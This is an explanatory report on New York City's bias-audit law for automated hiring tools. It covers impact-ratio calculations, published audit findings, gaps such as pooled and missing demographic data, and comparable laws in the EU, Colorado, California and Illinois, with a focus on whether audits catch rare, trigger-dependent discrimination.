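# Can Mandated Audits of Hiring Algorithms Detect Rare Conditional Misbehavior?

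## Hiring tools, bias audits and behavior that depends on a trigger

A hiring tool is software that scores, ranks, classifies or recommends job applicants and so substantially assists or replaces a human decision. Regulators also call it an automated employment decision tool, the term used in New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*. That law forbids employers to use such software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Its definition excludes spreadsheets and junk email filters. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that puts the share of US employers screening or ranking applicants by algorithm at over 90%.

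The audits that New York requires compare how groups of applicants fare on average. A tool can do well on that comparison and still treat some applicants badly under a narrow condition, such as when they apply for a particular job or submit a certain kind of résumé. Whether an audit would detect this depends on what the tool does and what the auditor calculates.

### From application to interview

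Bommasani and colleagues analyzed records from pymetrics, a company that scores job applicants. Employers send applicants to the pymetrics website to play 12 or 16 short games, which the company designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. A statistical model turns the record of play into a score between 0 and 1. The output is "recommend" for scores above 0.5 and "do not recommend" for scores below it. The employer then decides whom to interview.

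A person formally makes the decision, but the average position drew 2,404 applications, far more than anyone was going to read, so the researchers treat "do not recommend" as a rejection. On average, the models recommended about 58% of the applicants for a position, so the process probably ended there for the other 42%. Other tools read résumés or score recorded interviews, but they are used at the same stage, between many applications and few interviews.

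A vendor builds or sells the hiring tool, and the employer that uses it is legally responsible for having it audited under Local Law 144. The employer may know very little about how the tool works. At pymetrics, a client influenced its model mainly by choosing at least 50 current employees in the role, whose game results served as examples of what to look for. The vendor did the rest, and some clients saw the result only as a red, yellow or green mark. Even so, Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), an analysis for employers, warns that plaintiffs will generally sue the company that used the tool to make its decisions, regardless of who wrote the code.

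One model can also serve several employers. Bommasani and colleagues counted 42 pymetrics models that screened applicants at more than one company. A fault in a shared model affects every company that uses it, but each company sees only its own applicants.

### What a bias audit calculates

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor. It says the auditor must, at a minimum, calculate how often the tool favors applicants of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. Employers must publish a summary of the results. DCWP set enforcement to begin on July 5, 2023.

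The arithmetic is simple. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, illustrate it with 100 men and 100 women who apply for the same role. The tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, so the rates here are 0.5 and 0.4. The impact ratio divides each group's rate by the rate of the most successful group:

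- men: 0.5 / 0.5 = 1
- women: 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

(Some tools produce a score and advance nobody. For those the auditor uses a scoring rate instead, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample.)

A ratio of 0.8 is exactly the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb. Under the *Code of Federal Regulations* (2024), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure puts a group at a substantial disadvantage. The women in the example just meet the threshold. If the tool had advanced 39 of them instead of 40, their ratio would have been 0.78. A difference of one applicant means little, which is one reason why a ratio below 0.8 calls for a closer look but doesn't settle whether the employer broke the law.

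Local Law 144 does not use even this threshold as a pass mark. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.6 must publish the number, but DCWP confirms that the law requires no specific action in response. An impact ratio can't prove that hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", though Gerchick and colleagues quote one outlet's early coverage as saying that companies would have to prove this. The ratio compares two averages over whatever applications went into the calculation, and it doesn't show why the tool rejected anyone. It also covers only the characteristics that the law lists, which do not include age, disability or pregnancy.

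### Three kinds of trigger

Conditional misbehavior is harmful or unlawful behavior that a tool shows only when some condition, called the trigger, is met. The tool may behave normally when the trigger is absent, so the problem differs from that of a tool that is somewhat unfair to everyone in a group.

The trigger may be a particular job, employer or period. A retailer's screener might treat men and women alike for cashiers and warehouse staff but mark women down for night-shift supervisor. The pymetrics dataset shows a similar pattern. Every racial group had an impact ratio above 0.8 across the whole dataset, but when Bommasani and colleagues examined positions individually, about 11% of those they could test showed adverse impact against Black applicants, meaning a gap that was both large and statistically significant.

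A content trigger is something in the application or in the instructions that the tool receives with it. For example, a résumé screener might lower the score of anyone who mentions captaining a women's football team. Such a trigger can appear in applications for any job in any month, so a breakdown by position will not isolate it.

The trigger could also be test status, meaning whether someone is testing the tool. A vendor might give the auditor a carefully tuned copy of its screener but use a different version on real applicants. Or the screener might be lenient with made-up résumés because they lack some detail that real ones always have. There seems to be no public case of a hiring tool that behaves well only for its auditor, so for now this trigger is only a possibility that audits have to consider. The nearest evidence concerns how auditors choose what to test. Gerchick and colleagues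 criticize audits that rely on test data, meaning any data other than records of the tool's real use. They also relay a concern about "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors pick the data or models that give the most flattering result. Here people, rather than the tool, cause the difference between what the auditor sees and what applicants get.

How often a trigger occurs matters as much as what kind it is. The trigger rate, *q*, is the share of a group's applications that meet the trigger condition. *q* can be tiny even if the tool rejects everyone who meets the condition.

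### Accidents, planted rules and the law

Any of these triggers can arise by accident. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) recounts the best-known example, a résumé-ranking model at Amazon that came to public notice in 2018. The model had learned a content trigger in training and marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". A segment trigger can arise if an employer chooses a lopsided group of current staff as the model's examples for one job, and the damage may stay within that job. A test-status trigger can arise if a vendor's test system is running an older version of the model.

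Someone can also plant a trigger deliberately. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal workplace discrimination law, sued the online tutoring company iTutorGroup, alleging that it had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The EEOC alleged that the software rejected more than 200 qualified applicants in the United States because of their age. One of them exposed the pattern by applying twice. According to the trade publication HR Dive, citing the agency's complaint, she was rejected immediately when she applied with her real birth date. About a day later she submitted the same information with a more recent birth date and was offered an interview. iTutorGroup denied the allegations and settled for $365,000.

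As the law firm Seyfarth points out, the complaint describes only a form that asked for a date of birth and a rule that acted on the answer. News reports often present this as an AI case, but it is not evidence about what learned models do. It does show that a planted condition can be a line or two of ordinary software.

Which of the two it was matters less legally than one might think. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, where an employer intends to discriminate, from disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group. The Supreme Court established that disparate impact does not require intent in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about an employer that required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for jobs where neither had much to do with performance. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII,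 the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991. An employer can still defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, but not knowing what the software was doing is no defense of that kind. Local Law 144 defines its audit as a test for disparate impact, so the auditor does not have to work out what anyone intended.

The federal government now disputes part of this. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that liability should reach only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Under that standard, a trigger that arose by accident would often not create liability. The opinion also says that the Uniform Guidelines, the 1978 federal rules that contain the four-fifths rule, are unconstitutional. The EEOC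 has drafted a proposal to rescind them and, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, has sent it to the White House for review. But a Justice Department opinion cannot repeal a statute, and the *Daily Report* analysis notes that disparate impact remains a basis for liability unless Congress amends Title VII or the Supreme Court overrules its earlier decisions. A separate city law requires New York's audit.

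### The career-break screener

Suppose, for example, that a screener advances half of all applicants, men and women alike, except that it rejects every woman whose résumé shows a career break of more than two years. Men with the same break advance at the usual rate. One in a hundred applications from women meets the condition, so *q* is 1%. The screener discriminates completely against these women but works normally for everyone else.

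No one has caught a real tool following this rule, and there is some evidence against assuming that language models disfavor candidates with employment gaps. *BiasLab* (2026) presented ten models with the claim that candidates with a gap perform as well on the job as those without one, and with the reverse of that claim. On balance, all ten models' answers favored the candidates with gaps. This doesn't rule the behavior out, because a model may score résumés in a way that doesn't match the claims it endorses when asked. A model could also plausibly learn such a rule from past human decisions. The same study cites research that associated interrupted work histories with wage penalties of up to 31% for mothers returning to work.

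Human employers have done something similar. In 1966 the Martin Marietta Corporation told a job applicant, Ida Phillips, that it was not accepting applications from women with pre-school-age children, though it employed men with children that age. Phillips sued, and her case reached the US Supreme Court as *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corp.* (1971). Women made up 70–75% of the applicants for the position and 75–80% of the people hired, so their selection rate was at least as high as men's, and an audit by sex would have given them an impact ratio of 1. The trial court had concluded that there was "no question of bias against women as such". The Supreme Court set the judgment aside because the law does not permit one hiring policy for women with young children and another for men with young children. It sent the case back to give the company a chance to prove that the distinction was necessary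 for the job.

The company told Phillips its rule, whereas an applicant to the career-break screener would receive only a rejection. An auditor trying to catch the behavior therefore needs to know whether the audit's number changes when the behavior occurs and, if it does, whether the auditor could then find the cause.

Detecting a change in outcomes and identifying its cause are separate problems. If women's impact ratio at an employer dropped from 0.95 to 0.78, the auditor would know that something had changed, but a new mix of applicants or a badly built model for one job could explain the drop just as well as a rule about career breaks. The iTutorGroup applicant had no selection rates, but she had submitted two applications that differed only in birth date, and this paired test pointed to the birth date as the cause.

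Under *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), which the Office of Legal Counsel discusses at length, a plaintiff who shows a statistical disparity must also identify the specific employment practice that caused it. Even the employer may be unable to do this for a learned model. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that without guardrails these systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain.

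## What the laws require auditors to measure

Local Law 144 specifies almost nothing about how to conduct a bias audit. The New York City Council's *Int 1894-2020*, the bill that became the law, requires a bias audit to include testing the tool. The calculations are in a rule that the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) proposed in September 2022, rewrote that December after public comments, and revised again before adopting. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* contains the text that auditors now follow. DCWP's official page for the rule, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, lists no amendment since the rule took effect.

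### Which tools need an audit

A tool needs an audit only if it meets two conditions. First, the software must produce a simplified output, such as a score, tag, recommendation or ranking, and a computer must have at least partly determined which inputs to use and how to weight them. Software that only transcribes an interview or extracts text from a PDF doesn't count. Second, the employer must rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

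The condition about use excludes many uses of these tools. If an employer gives the tool's score and a recruiter's rating equal weight, the score doesn't outweigh the rating, so on a plain reading the employer needs no audit, even though a low score could get any applicant rejected.

The condition about software has a stranger result. If a person simply typed in the age cutoffs that the EEOC alleged at iTutorGroup, no computer chose the inputs or the weights. A standalone filter of that kind would probably fall outside the audit requirement altogether, so one of the easiest ways to plant a trigger is also one that the audit doesn't reach. (It can still be illegal discrimination, of course.)

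The rule also defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position. Some software screens profiles to select people to invite to apply. The people it screens aren't candidates yet, so they don't appear in the audit either.

### What the auditor calculates

The auditor calculates impact ratios from selection rates if the tool moves people forward, and from scoring rates if it only gives scores. If the tool sorts people into classes, such as leadership styles, the auditor repeats the calculation for each class.

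The auditor does all this once by sex, once by race or ethnicity, and once by the two combined. The categories come from the EEO-1, a form on which employers report their workforce's makeup to the EEOC. Two sexes and seven racial and ethnic categories make 14 combinations.

DCWP illustrates the calculation with an employer that wants to screen résumés for a job posting. The employer asks the vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives an independent auditor selection records that it has collected from multiple employers. These are some of the results:

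| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.979 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| White women | 385 | 197 | 51.2% | 0.981 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

The tool selects men and women at almost the same rate. Rates vary more across groups that combine sex and race. White men have the highest rate, so every other group's ratio is its rate divided by theirs. Only Native American or Alaska Native women have a ratio below four-fifths, and there are 17 of them. If the tool had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90.

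The final rule lets auditors omit the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Here 2% is about 51 people, so the auditor could omit the ratios for three of the 14 combined groups, including the only ratio below 0.8. The auditor must justify each omission and still publish the group's size and selection rate, so readers can calculate the missing ratio.

A percentage cutoff is an odd way to deal with small groups, though. DCWP's other example is a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Two percent of 168 is about three, so the auditor can't leave out any group, even though two of the combined groups have only four members each. In a group of four, one person changes the rate by 25 percentage points.

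The résumé example also leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown, about 9% of everyone the tool assessed. The auditor must publish how many such people there were but doesn't have to report their outcomes, so the tool could have rejected all 250 without changing any ratio.

DCWP seems to have made a mistake in this example. Its table by race gives Hispanic applicants a selection rate of 50% (204 of 408) and an impact ratio of 0.97. But the combined table gives rates of 43.9% for Hispanic men and 43.2% for Hispanic women, which can't average 50%. Together, those two groups have 172 selected out of 395, so the ratio should apparently be 0.84. The two tables agree on the other six rows. An advantage of New York's approach is that the published counts are detailed enough for an outsider to catch this kind of error.

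For scoring tools, the scoring rate records only which side of the median an applicant falls on. Suppose half of the men and half of the women score above the median, but the men in the upper half score around 90 and the women around 60. The impact ratio is 1, but an employer that interviews only people who score above 80 would interview no women. Holistic AI, a company that audits such tools, warned in a public comment on DCWP's page that the metric could be misleading when score distributions have two peaks, but DCWP kept the metric.

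### Whose applications go into the calculation

An audit must normally use historical data, meaning records of the tool's real use by one or more employers. An employer may rely on data pooled from several employers if it gave the auditor its own records or has never used the tool.

DCWP gives three examples. A first-time user may rely on other employers' records or on test data. An employment agency with only six months of records, too few to audit alone, may pool them with other employers' records or use test data. An employer with three years of plentiful records may not use test data, but its audit can use either its own records or records pooled from multiple employers.

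That last choice could hide a segment trigger. Suppose the impact ratio for women is 0.7 in the employer's own records and 0.95 in the pool. The employer may publish the pool's figure. It must give the auditor its own records for "use and consideration", but the auditor doesn't have to report them separately.

An auditor may use test data if there isn't enough historical data "to conduct a statistically significant bias audit". This condition is unclear because statistical significance describes a difference between groups, and a few hundred applications may be enough to establish a large difference but too few to establish a small one. The rule sets no minimum, although the software company retrain.ai raised the question of adequate sample sizes in its comments. An auditor who uses test data must explain why and describe where the data came from, but the rule doesn't require the data to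 resemble the employer's applicants.

It also sets no limit on how old the records can be and doesn't require them all to come from the current version of the tool. If the vendor replaced the model last month, an auditor with three years of records could be averaging 35 months of the old model's behavior with one month of the new one's.

### Who audits, and what the public sees

An auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor can't be employed by the vendor or the employer, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The rule doesn't require auditors to hold a license, pass an exam or meet a professional standard. One commenter on the draft said that auditing is itself an industry whose members might favor large clients, and wanted the city to regulate auditors too.

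The employer must post the results on the employment section of its website, or link to a site that has them. The summary has to include:

- the date of the audit and the source of the data, with an explanation
- the number of applicants in each category, with their selection or scoring rates and impact ratios
- the number of people of unknown category

The employer must also post the date it began using the tool and keep everything posted for at least six months after last using the tool. It must give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool, but it doesn't have to offer them another selection process.

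According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that the city's enforcement of the law was "ineffective".

### What the rule leaves out

The required calculations are a minimum, and an auditor is free to do more. But an audit can satisfy Local Law 144 without any of the following:

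- **A pass mark or a remedy.** In the "culture fit" example, white applicants have an impact ratio of 0.58 and Asian women 0.33. The employer may go on using the tool.
- **A check that the tool works.** A screener that picked applicants by lottery would do very well on impact ratios, given enough applicants.
- **Results for each job or employer.** The résumé example doesn't reveal how many employers supplied records, or for which jobs.
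- **Age or disability.** The auditor compares only sex, race and ethnicity.
- **An inspection of the inputs or the model.** The auditor can work entirely from a list of outcomes.
- **Paired tests.** Nobody has to submit two applications that differ in one feature.
- **A new test when the tool changes.** A vendor could update the model the day after the audit, and the employer could rely on the old numbers for the rest of the year. One could argue that a sufficiently different model is a new tool and needs its own audit, but the rule doesn't define how much change that would take.

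Some of these omissions have a reasonable defense. NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, told DCWP in an objection to the ten-day notice period that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted positions in one fiscal year, or about 29 per position. If an auditor divided 29 applicants among 14 combined groups, most of the ratios would be noise. That is a reason to group similar jobs, but it doesn't explain why a retailer with thousands of cashier applicants may merge them with its software engineering applicants.

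The omission of inputs matters most for the career-break screener. To calculate everything the rule requires, an auditor needs only each applicant's sex, race or ethnicity, and outcome. These data don't include career breaks, so the auditor could do every step correctly and never learn that any applicant had one.

### How other laws compare

Of the five laws in this table, only New York City's requires an outside audit. None explicitly requires a paired test or separate bias results for each job.

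| | New York City: Local Law 144 | EU: AI Act | Colorado: SB 26-189 | California: civil-rights rules | Illinois: Human Rights Act amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main approach** | Yearly outside audit | Vendor's own risk management and assessment | Notice, records and human review | Ban on discrimination, with credit for testing | Ban on discrimination |
| **Bias testing** | Required, with fixed metrics | Required, but the vendor chooses the metrics | Not required | Encouraged | Not required |
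| **Pass mark** | None | Vendor sets its own thresholds | None | None | None |
| **Accuracy checks** | Not required | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| **Age and disability** | Outside the audit | Within the vendor's assessment of risks | No testing | Within the ban | Within the ban |
| **If the tool changes** | No explicit duty until the next yearly audit | New assessment after a substantial modification | Vendor notifies employer of material updates | Recency of testing counts in a lawsuit | No testing duty |
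| **Status, December 2026** | Enforced since July 5, 2023 | High-risk duties start December 2, 2027 | Starts January 1, 2027 | In force since October 1, 2025 | In force since January 1, 2026 |

#### European Union

The AI Act treats software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Most of the duties fall on the vendor, which the Act calls the provider. The vendor must manage risks throughout the system's life, test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and examine the training data for possible biases. The system must log events automatically, and the vendor must keep collecting data on the system's performance after the sale.

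This is better suited to finding triggers than a yearly ratio is. Logs could help an investigator reconstruct what a tool did with a particular application. The Act also requires measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, in which someone tampers with training data to plant a behavior. But vendors of employment systems assess their own compliance, and one that never thought of career breaks could test its screener conscientiously, miss the rule and still declare the system compliant.

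These duties don't bind anyone yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on July 27 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new date for employment systems is December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. The amendment also extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help vendors that can't compare outcomes by ethnicity because they have no data on it.

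#### Colorado

Colorado's legislature has moved away from testing. Its 2024 AI law would have imposed a duty of care, risk management and impact assessments, but the state repealed it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the new law as focused on transparency and consumer rights.

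The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires no audit, bias test or impact assessment, but it does require some useful records. Vendors must tell employers about a tool's known limitations and about material updates, which can include changes to model parameters or default settings. They must keep records such as version identifiers and changelogs for at least three years. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the employer must describe the tool's role to the applicant in plain language and explain how to request more information, including the tool's name and version number. The applicant can then ask the employer to correct false personal data, and can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

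If the career-break screener rejected a woman in Colorado, she would therefore learn that software had influenced the decision. The human reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output, and might notice that her career break was one of them. But the screener treated her differently because she is a woman with a break, and the reviewer could see that only by comparing her result with that of a man who also had a break. The law doesn't require this comparison. The vendor's documentation might not help either, because it has to cover only known risks, and nobody has to look for unknown ones.

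The act applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, and the attorney general must adopt detailed rules by then. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, responds to the October 6 draft on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The attorney general's office had offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw calls this too vague to plan around and asks that companies get at least twelve months after the final rules to adjust.

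Elon Musk's x.AI challenged the 2024 law in federal court, and the court ordered the attorney general not to enforce it until 14 days after a ruling on x.AI's preliminary injunction request. Davis Wright Tremaine point out that the order also covers any replacement the legislature enacted in the same session. Enforcement could therefore start after the law takes effect. On November 20, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave January 1 as the compliance date.

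#### California and Illinois

California's Civil Rights Council adopted rules in 2025 that apply the state's ban on employment discrimination to automated systems. The rules don't require employers to test these systems, but if an applicant sues, the employer's testing, or lack of it, counts as evidence. So do the quality, scope and recency of the tests, and the employer's response to the results. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. An employer that had recently tested a system on its own jobs would presumably be in a better position than one with only a pooled ratio from last year.

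Separate California rules under the state's privacy law start on January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they apply only when a business uses software for a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must analyze the output and any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A covered business must generally offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human. There is an exception for tools that only assess whether an applicant can do the job, if they work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. These conditions give a business that wants to use the exception a good reason to test its tool.

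Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to forbid employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in recruitment, hiring and other employment decisions. Employers also can't use zip codes as a proxy for such a group, and they have to notify people that they are using AI. In principle, the ban on discriminatory effects covers every kind of trigger, however rare, but somebody has to find the trigger first, and the amendment doesn't require anyone to look for it.

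New York State has a similar ban, which applies alongside the city's audit. Paul, Weiss' *New York State and City Employment Law Update* (2026) reports that the state has amended its Human Rights Law to expressly prohibit disparate impact. The employer's defense is narrow. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the practice must be consistent with business necessity, and there must be no less discriminatory practice that could serve the same need. So even though Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer to act on a low impact ratio, a plaintiff could still use that ratio as evidence in a state discrimination case.

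### Pressure on state and city laws

The federal government has also been trying to limit state regulation of AI. Gioino (2026), in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*, reports that the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. President Trump then created a Justice Department task force to sue states over such laws. Its first target was Colorado, which cut back its law five weeks after the suit began.

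The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect the city's own employees, but leaves the bias audit requirement unchanged. In September 2026 the council's speaker, Julie Menin, who used to run DCWP, announced bills that would require AI companies to get outside validation for any system they sell in the city and to build in a kill switch, with a hearing on October 5. Depending on how the council defines validation, the bills could require testing that goes well beyond impact ratios.

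Federal changes could still affect Local Law 144 indirectly. DCWP's rule defines the demographic categories as those employers must report on the federal EEO-1 form, so if the EEOC abolished or revised the form, DCWP might have to amend the rule to make clear which groups auditors should compare. The EEOC's plan to rescind the Uniform Guidelines wouldn't change how auditors calculate the impact ratio, because DCWP wrote the formula into its own rule.

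## What published audits and enforcement records show

New York City keeps no public register of bias audits. Employers post summaries on their own websites, so researchers have to find them first. Gerchick and colleagues, a team from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several universities, spent hundreds of hours searching over about 18 months, starting when enforcement began in July 2023. They read careers pages, job descriptions and privacy policies, searched for phrases that recurred in audits, and checked auditors' websites, where one audit often led to several more.

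They ended up with 44 reports from 31 organizations, the work of 11 auditors. Many reports cover more than one tool or job. Counting the results for each tool and job separately gives 116 audits. The team found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report says that more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software. (Not all such software is a hiring tool in the law's sense, so the gap doesn't measure how many companies broke the law.)

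Some of the evidence disappeared while researchers were collecting it. Employers and auditors often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. One report vanished before the researchers had saved a proper copy, so they had to drop it. Comparing two years of results is one of the few ways an outsider could notice that a tool's behavior had changed, and it requires both years' results to be available.

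### What data the auditors used

Three quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and for the other 9% the team couldn't tell.

Some of the test data had little to do with the tool. In at least one audit, which Conductor AI did in 2024 for a company called Landed, the scores of made-up applicants came from `random.uniform`, a Python function that returns a random number from a given range. If scores are random, about half of every large group scores above the median, so the impact ratios come out near 1 whatever the tool does to real people. An audit like this can't detect any misbehavior, conditional or not. In another audit, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group, which is possible but almost never happens with real applicants.

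Historical data describe real decisions, but Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. They point out that the share could be very small or even zero. Employers also choose their own cutoff scores. If one retailer interviews everyone who scores above 50 and another only those above 85, a ratio pooled across both may not describe either one.

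### The same results at different employers

The team also found silent duplicates, their term for identical results that appear more than once without explanation. Some were within a single report, and others were in reports from different employers. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from HireVue, a vendor of hiring assessments, and these audits seem to share some underlying calculations. For example, a table comparing men and women in the drug maker Pfizer's 2023 audit matches one in the discount clothing retailer Burlington's audit for interns and new graduates.

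All the silent duplicates were in audits by DCI Consulting Group. They don't show that anyone broke the rules. The city allows pooled data, and Gerchick and colleagues consider pooling a plausible explanation for the duplicates, though they couldn't confirm it.

Either way, if a segment trigger made the tool mark women down only at Burlington, Pfizer would publish a slightly worse number because of something that happened at another company. A reader who noticed the dip could not tell which employer it came from. Some of the audits also explicitly cover "all jobs", so the reader could not trace the dip to a particular job either.

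### What the ratios show

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. A full audit has 23 categories (two by sex, seven by race or ethnicity and 14 combined), so there are many chances for one of them to be low. All the low ratios involved race or ethnicity, alone or combined with sex. In 41% of the sets of results that contained a low ratio, a group of non-White applicants had less than four-fifths of the rate of a group of White applicants. The other 59% followed no clear pattern.

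The true figure may be higher than 53%, because the team analyzed the ratios as published, and many of the audits didn't follow the city's formula. The rule requires auditors to divide by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that did. For example, if three groups have selection rates of 60%, 50% and 42%, the rule gives the third group a ratio of 42 / 60 = 0.70. If the auditor divides by the second group's rate instead, the third group gets 0.84 and no longer falls below four-fifths. Most of the audits with a ratio above 1 were again DCI's audits of HireVue tools, where DCI's way of combining the data sometimes meant that the comparison group wasn't the one with the highest rate.

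An investigator cannot tell from a low published ratio whether a tool has a general bias or a segment trigger. Suppose an audit finds that a tool advances 50% of White applicants and 36% of Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.72. The tool might have a general bias, making it somewhat unfavorable to Black applicants for every job. Or it might have a segment trigger, advancing 50% of Black applicants for most jobs but only 10% for one job that attracts 35% of them, which also averages out to 36%.

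To tell them apart, the investigator would need results by job. In 62% of the audits, the researchers couldn't identify which job or jobs the tool was for. The reports generally gave no version number, and 86% of the audits lacked the legally required date on which the employer began using the tool. The required tables also contain no inputs, so even if they show something odd, the investigator can't use them to trace it to a content trigger such as a career break.

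Comparing years doesn't help much. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a counterpart from 2024. Some of the later reports seemed to reuse data from the same period as the earlier ones, so they wouldn't reveal any change made to the tool in between. Others mixed old and new data. If a ratio changed, a reader without version numbers couldn't tell whether the vendor had changed the tool or different people had applied.

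### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Auditors can only categorize applicants whose sex and race they know, and many applicants don't provide this information. In 83% of the audits, it was missing for some of the people the tool had assessed. In several, it was missing for far more people than had provided it.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference the missing applicants could make. Take one group, and let *n* be the number of its members who applied, *s* the number the tool selected, and *x* the number of applicants whose category is unknown. If all *x* of them belonged to the group, its real selection rate would be somewhere in this range:

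*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

The left side is the group's selection rate if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the right side is the rate if it selected them all. Dividing both sides by the selection rate of the most successful group, which the team holds fixed, gives the lowest and highest possible impact ratios.

For example, suppose 200 men, 200 women and 50 people of unknown sex apply. The tool selects 100 of the men and 90 of the women.

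| Assumption about the 50 people | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the audit | 45% | 0.90 |
| All 50 are women | 36% to 56% | 0.72 to 1.12 |
| 25 are women, the same share as among known applicants | 40% to 51% | 0.80 to 1.02 |

Under the extreme assumption that every applicant of unknown sex or race belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that these applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

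I would read the two percentages as a measure of how little the published ratios establish about adverse impact. Neither is an estimate of how many tools have an adverse impact. Some of the ratios were already below 0.8, and the rest fall below it only if the tool rejects every unknown applicant in the group. The researchers say this extreme assumption is unlikely to hold. They also think the milder one is unlikely to hold, because earlier research suggests that people who withhold this information differ from people who give it.

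Small groups are affected most. In the city's résumé-screening example from the previous section, the 226 Black men have an impact ratio of 0.806, and 250 applicants are of unknown sex or race. By this formula, the Black men's ratio could be as low as 0.38.

A rare trigger has a small effect compared with ranges like these. The career-break screener, which rejects the 1% of women who have a long break, lowers women's selection rate from 50% to 49.5% and their impact ratio from 1 to 0.99. In the example above, the uncertainty from 50 missing answers is 40 times as large as this drop in the impact ratio.

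A trigger could also mainly affect people whom the audit leaves out. For example, a screener might mark down applicants who leave optional fields blank. Many of them would presumably skip the demographic questions too, so their rejections wouldn't enter any ratio. The auditor could check for this by calculating a selection rate for applicants whose demographics are unknown, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend, but the city doesn't require it.

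Some companies still drew firm conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had made sure its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though the audits lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The team found no published audit by that auditor in which a tool had failed.

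### Employers that publish nothing

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier count covering 391 employers. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for audit reports and for notices telling applicants about the use of a hiring tool. They searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

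That is about 5%, and a purely random sample would probably have produced less, because the researchers included employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot study. They drew the rest of the sample from employers that hire Cornell graduates and from large internship providers. The sample leans toward professional jobs, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or fast food.

No audit was found on the websites of 95% of these employers, but Wright and colleagues argue that nobody can know how many of them were breaking the law. Such an employer might not use a hiring tool, might never have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, perhaps because recruiters give other criteria equal weight. It might have commissioned an audit and kept it private, or posted it where nobody would find it. The researchers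 call this situation "null compliance," in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others are violating the law.

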